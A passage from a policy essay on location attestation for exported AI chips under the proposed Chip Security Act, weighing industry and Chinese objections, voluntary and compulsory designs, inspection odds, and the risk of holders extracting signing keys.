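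Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance. The Super Micro case supports her objection, since a few weeks' notice would make it easier to fill a room with replica servers.

### Objections from Nvidia and from China

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building a kill switch or backdoor into chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He distinguished this from optional software that the user controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

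The industry group's doubts about feasibility look weak. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but it now runs a service based on the same principle.

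The security objection is stronger, but its strength depends on the chip's design. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that the bill requires no GPS tracking or kill switch. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts a shutdown order. Still, *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that even compulsory location checks could create openings for attackers.

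Opponents also worry about trust. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it. On this view, the same signed reply is worse for the holder when a government demands it.

China's reaction gives this argument some support. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell there, and cited American calls for tracking features. When the three bills moved towards the defence bill a year later, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing would have reason to oppose any effective controls, so its complaints are poor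 evidence that the mechanism is unsafe, but they could persuade lawful customers to buy Chinese chips.

Supporters have commercial interests too. NBC News reports that GeoComply, which sells location checks to streaming and gambling firms, signed a letter backing the act.

### Two designs and three holders

In a voluntary design, owners whose chips attest their location get a benefit such as a simpler licence or faster approval. The government already has a similar arrangement with approved data centres, which can receive chips without a separate licence for each order if they keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because BIS would not have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling.

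In a compulsory design, every exported chip must attest to its location, and the mechanism has to resist an owner who wants to disable it. A stricter version adds a lock that disables any chip that can't show it is in a permitted place.

| Holder | Voluntary attestation | Compulsory reports | Compulsory reports with a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant cloud company | Reports to get faster approval | Reports | Reports, but could lose service by mistake |
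| Careless reseller | Takes part only if its supply depends on it | Sells chips that report once installed | Sells chips that fail in banned places |
| Smuggler | Doesn't take part | Cuts the chip off from the landmark | Has to defeat the lock |

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 10,000 chips and can rent each one out for $2 an hour. Fully rented, they would bring in $14.4 million in 30 days. If attestation gets the licence approved a month sooner, that income easily justifies running a free program. Under a compulsory design, the company would report anyway but would gain no advantage over less careful rivals. A lock would also add the risk of a fault that stops all its chips, which would cost it $480,000 a day in rent.

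A careless reseller asks few questions about its customers, though it doesn't set out to break the law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for diversion after a resale unless they know about it. But they aren't allowed to ignore warning signs, and foreign resellers are themselves liable under US rules. The reseller network consists of many small firms around the world, so BIS can't watch them all.

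The reseller doesn't run the chips, so it may not care whether its customers get licences faster. Nvidia could change that by making future supplies depend on how many of the reseller's past chips have reported from permitted places. Suppose the reseller sells 1,000 chips a year at a profit of $1,500 each. It would risk losing $1.5 million a year by not checking its customers, so it would probably pay $50,000 for proper checks. But if a smuggler offers an extra $5,000 a chip, a dishonest reseller could make an extra $5 million at once by selling the smuggler all 1,000, which is more than three years' normal profit.

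Smugglers ignore the voluntary design, and they can evade compulsory reports by running the chips on a network that never contacts a landmark. Failing to report would be illegal, but they already break the law by having the chips. Like the foreign propagandists whom disclaimer laws can't reach, they have little to fear from one more offence. Only a lock they can't break would limit what they can do with the chips.

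### What silence reveals

A missing report from a chip is easier to interpret than a missing mark on a photograph, because the manufacturer knows how many chips it made and which key is in each, while nobody knows which photographs ever had a mark. If BIS also had a central register of owners, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, it could see which chips had not reported and who was supposed to have them.

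Suppose a region has received 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them. Honest cloud companies attest the locations of 90,000 under a voluntary scheme. The other 5,000 belong to honest owners who don't take part, perhaps because they keep their servers off the internet for security. If an inspector picked chips at random from the whole register, she would find one missing 5% of the time. If she picked only from the 10,000 unattested chips, she would find one missing 50% of the time. The benefits that attracted honest companies to the scheme therefore make each inspection ten times as likely to find a missing chip.

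For inspections, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send particular chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a company with 1,000 chips has secretly moved a tenth of them, the chance that 20 random requests include at least one missing chip is about

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 88\%.$$

They expect such requests to add little to a data centre's normal replacements, but that depends on the number of requests. At the 0.45% rate, this company would normally replace only four or five chips a year. Checking silent chips first would spare most honest owners the trouble.

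The search can help investigators find a front company and block its next order, but it doesn't recover the 5,000 chips. US inspectors can't enter a data centre in Shenzhen, and if a chip never contacts a landmark, they have no address to pass on to anyone who could.

A correct location report also doesn't show who is using the chip, which is what BIS most wants to know. A chip in Johor can report its location correctly while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department has introduced separate rules on remote access, and another bill attached to the defence package would also address it. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, because the delay between the chip and the landmark is the same whoever rents the chip.

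### When the holder has the key

All these location checks assume that the secret key stays inside the chip. Diikun (2026), in *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel*, states the same assumption for phones, whose attestations are sound only if the secure hardware doesn't leak the key. In 2025, researchers obtained attestation keys from hardware in their possession.

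Forgery by the holder is therefore the central risk. Unlike a software developer, who wants to protect a signing key from thieves, a smuggler wants to extract the key from his own chip. He can keep trying for as long as he likes without anyone noticing his failed attempts. If he succeeds, a computer in Johor can sign the landmark's random numbers while the chip runs in Shenzhen, and the reply will arrive in 4 milliseconds with a valid signature. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the key can be, but it shows where the chip is only if the key has not left it.

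A front company that buys chips for a final owner in China has a reason to forge their location attestations, because it has to account for the chips. The final owner has no need to do so unless the chips have a location lock. More generous benefits for attestation would strengthen the front company's reason to cheat. A voluntary scheme can therefore tolerate chips that don't attest, but it still needs keys that are hard to extract.

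Each chip has its own key, so forgery costs more than it does with cameras, where one stolen key can sign any number of pictures. A front company that has moved 1,000 chips needs 1,000 keys. But if extracting each key cost $1,000, that would add only about 3% to the price of a $30,000 chip. The manufacturer could revoke the key of any chip it found in the wrong place, but the chip would still be able to compute.

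Physical checks make forgery harder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm serial numbers by having a running chip sign a message, which the replicas in the Super Micro case could not have done. A more sophisticated replica might contain a cheap computer that signs the message with an extracted key, so the inspector could also give the chip a demanding calculation that such a computer would not finish within a time limit.
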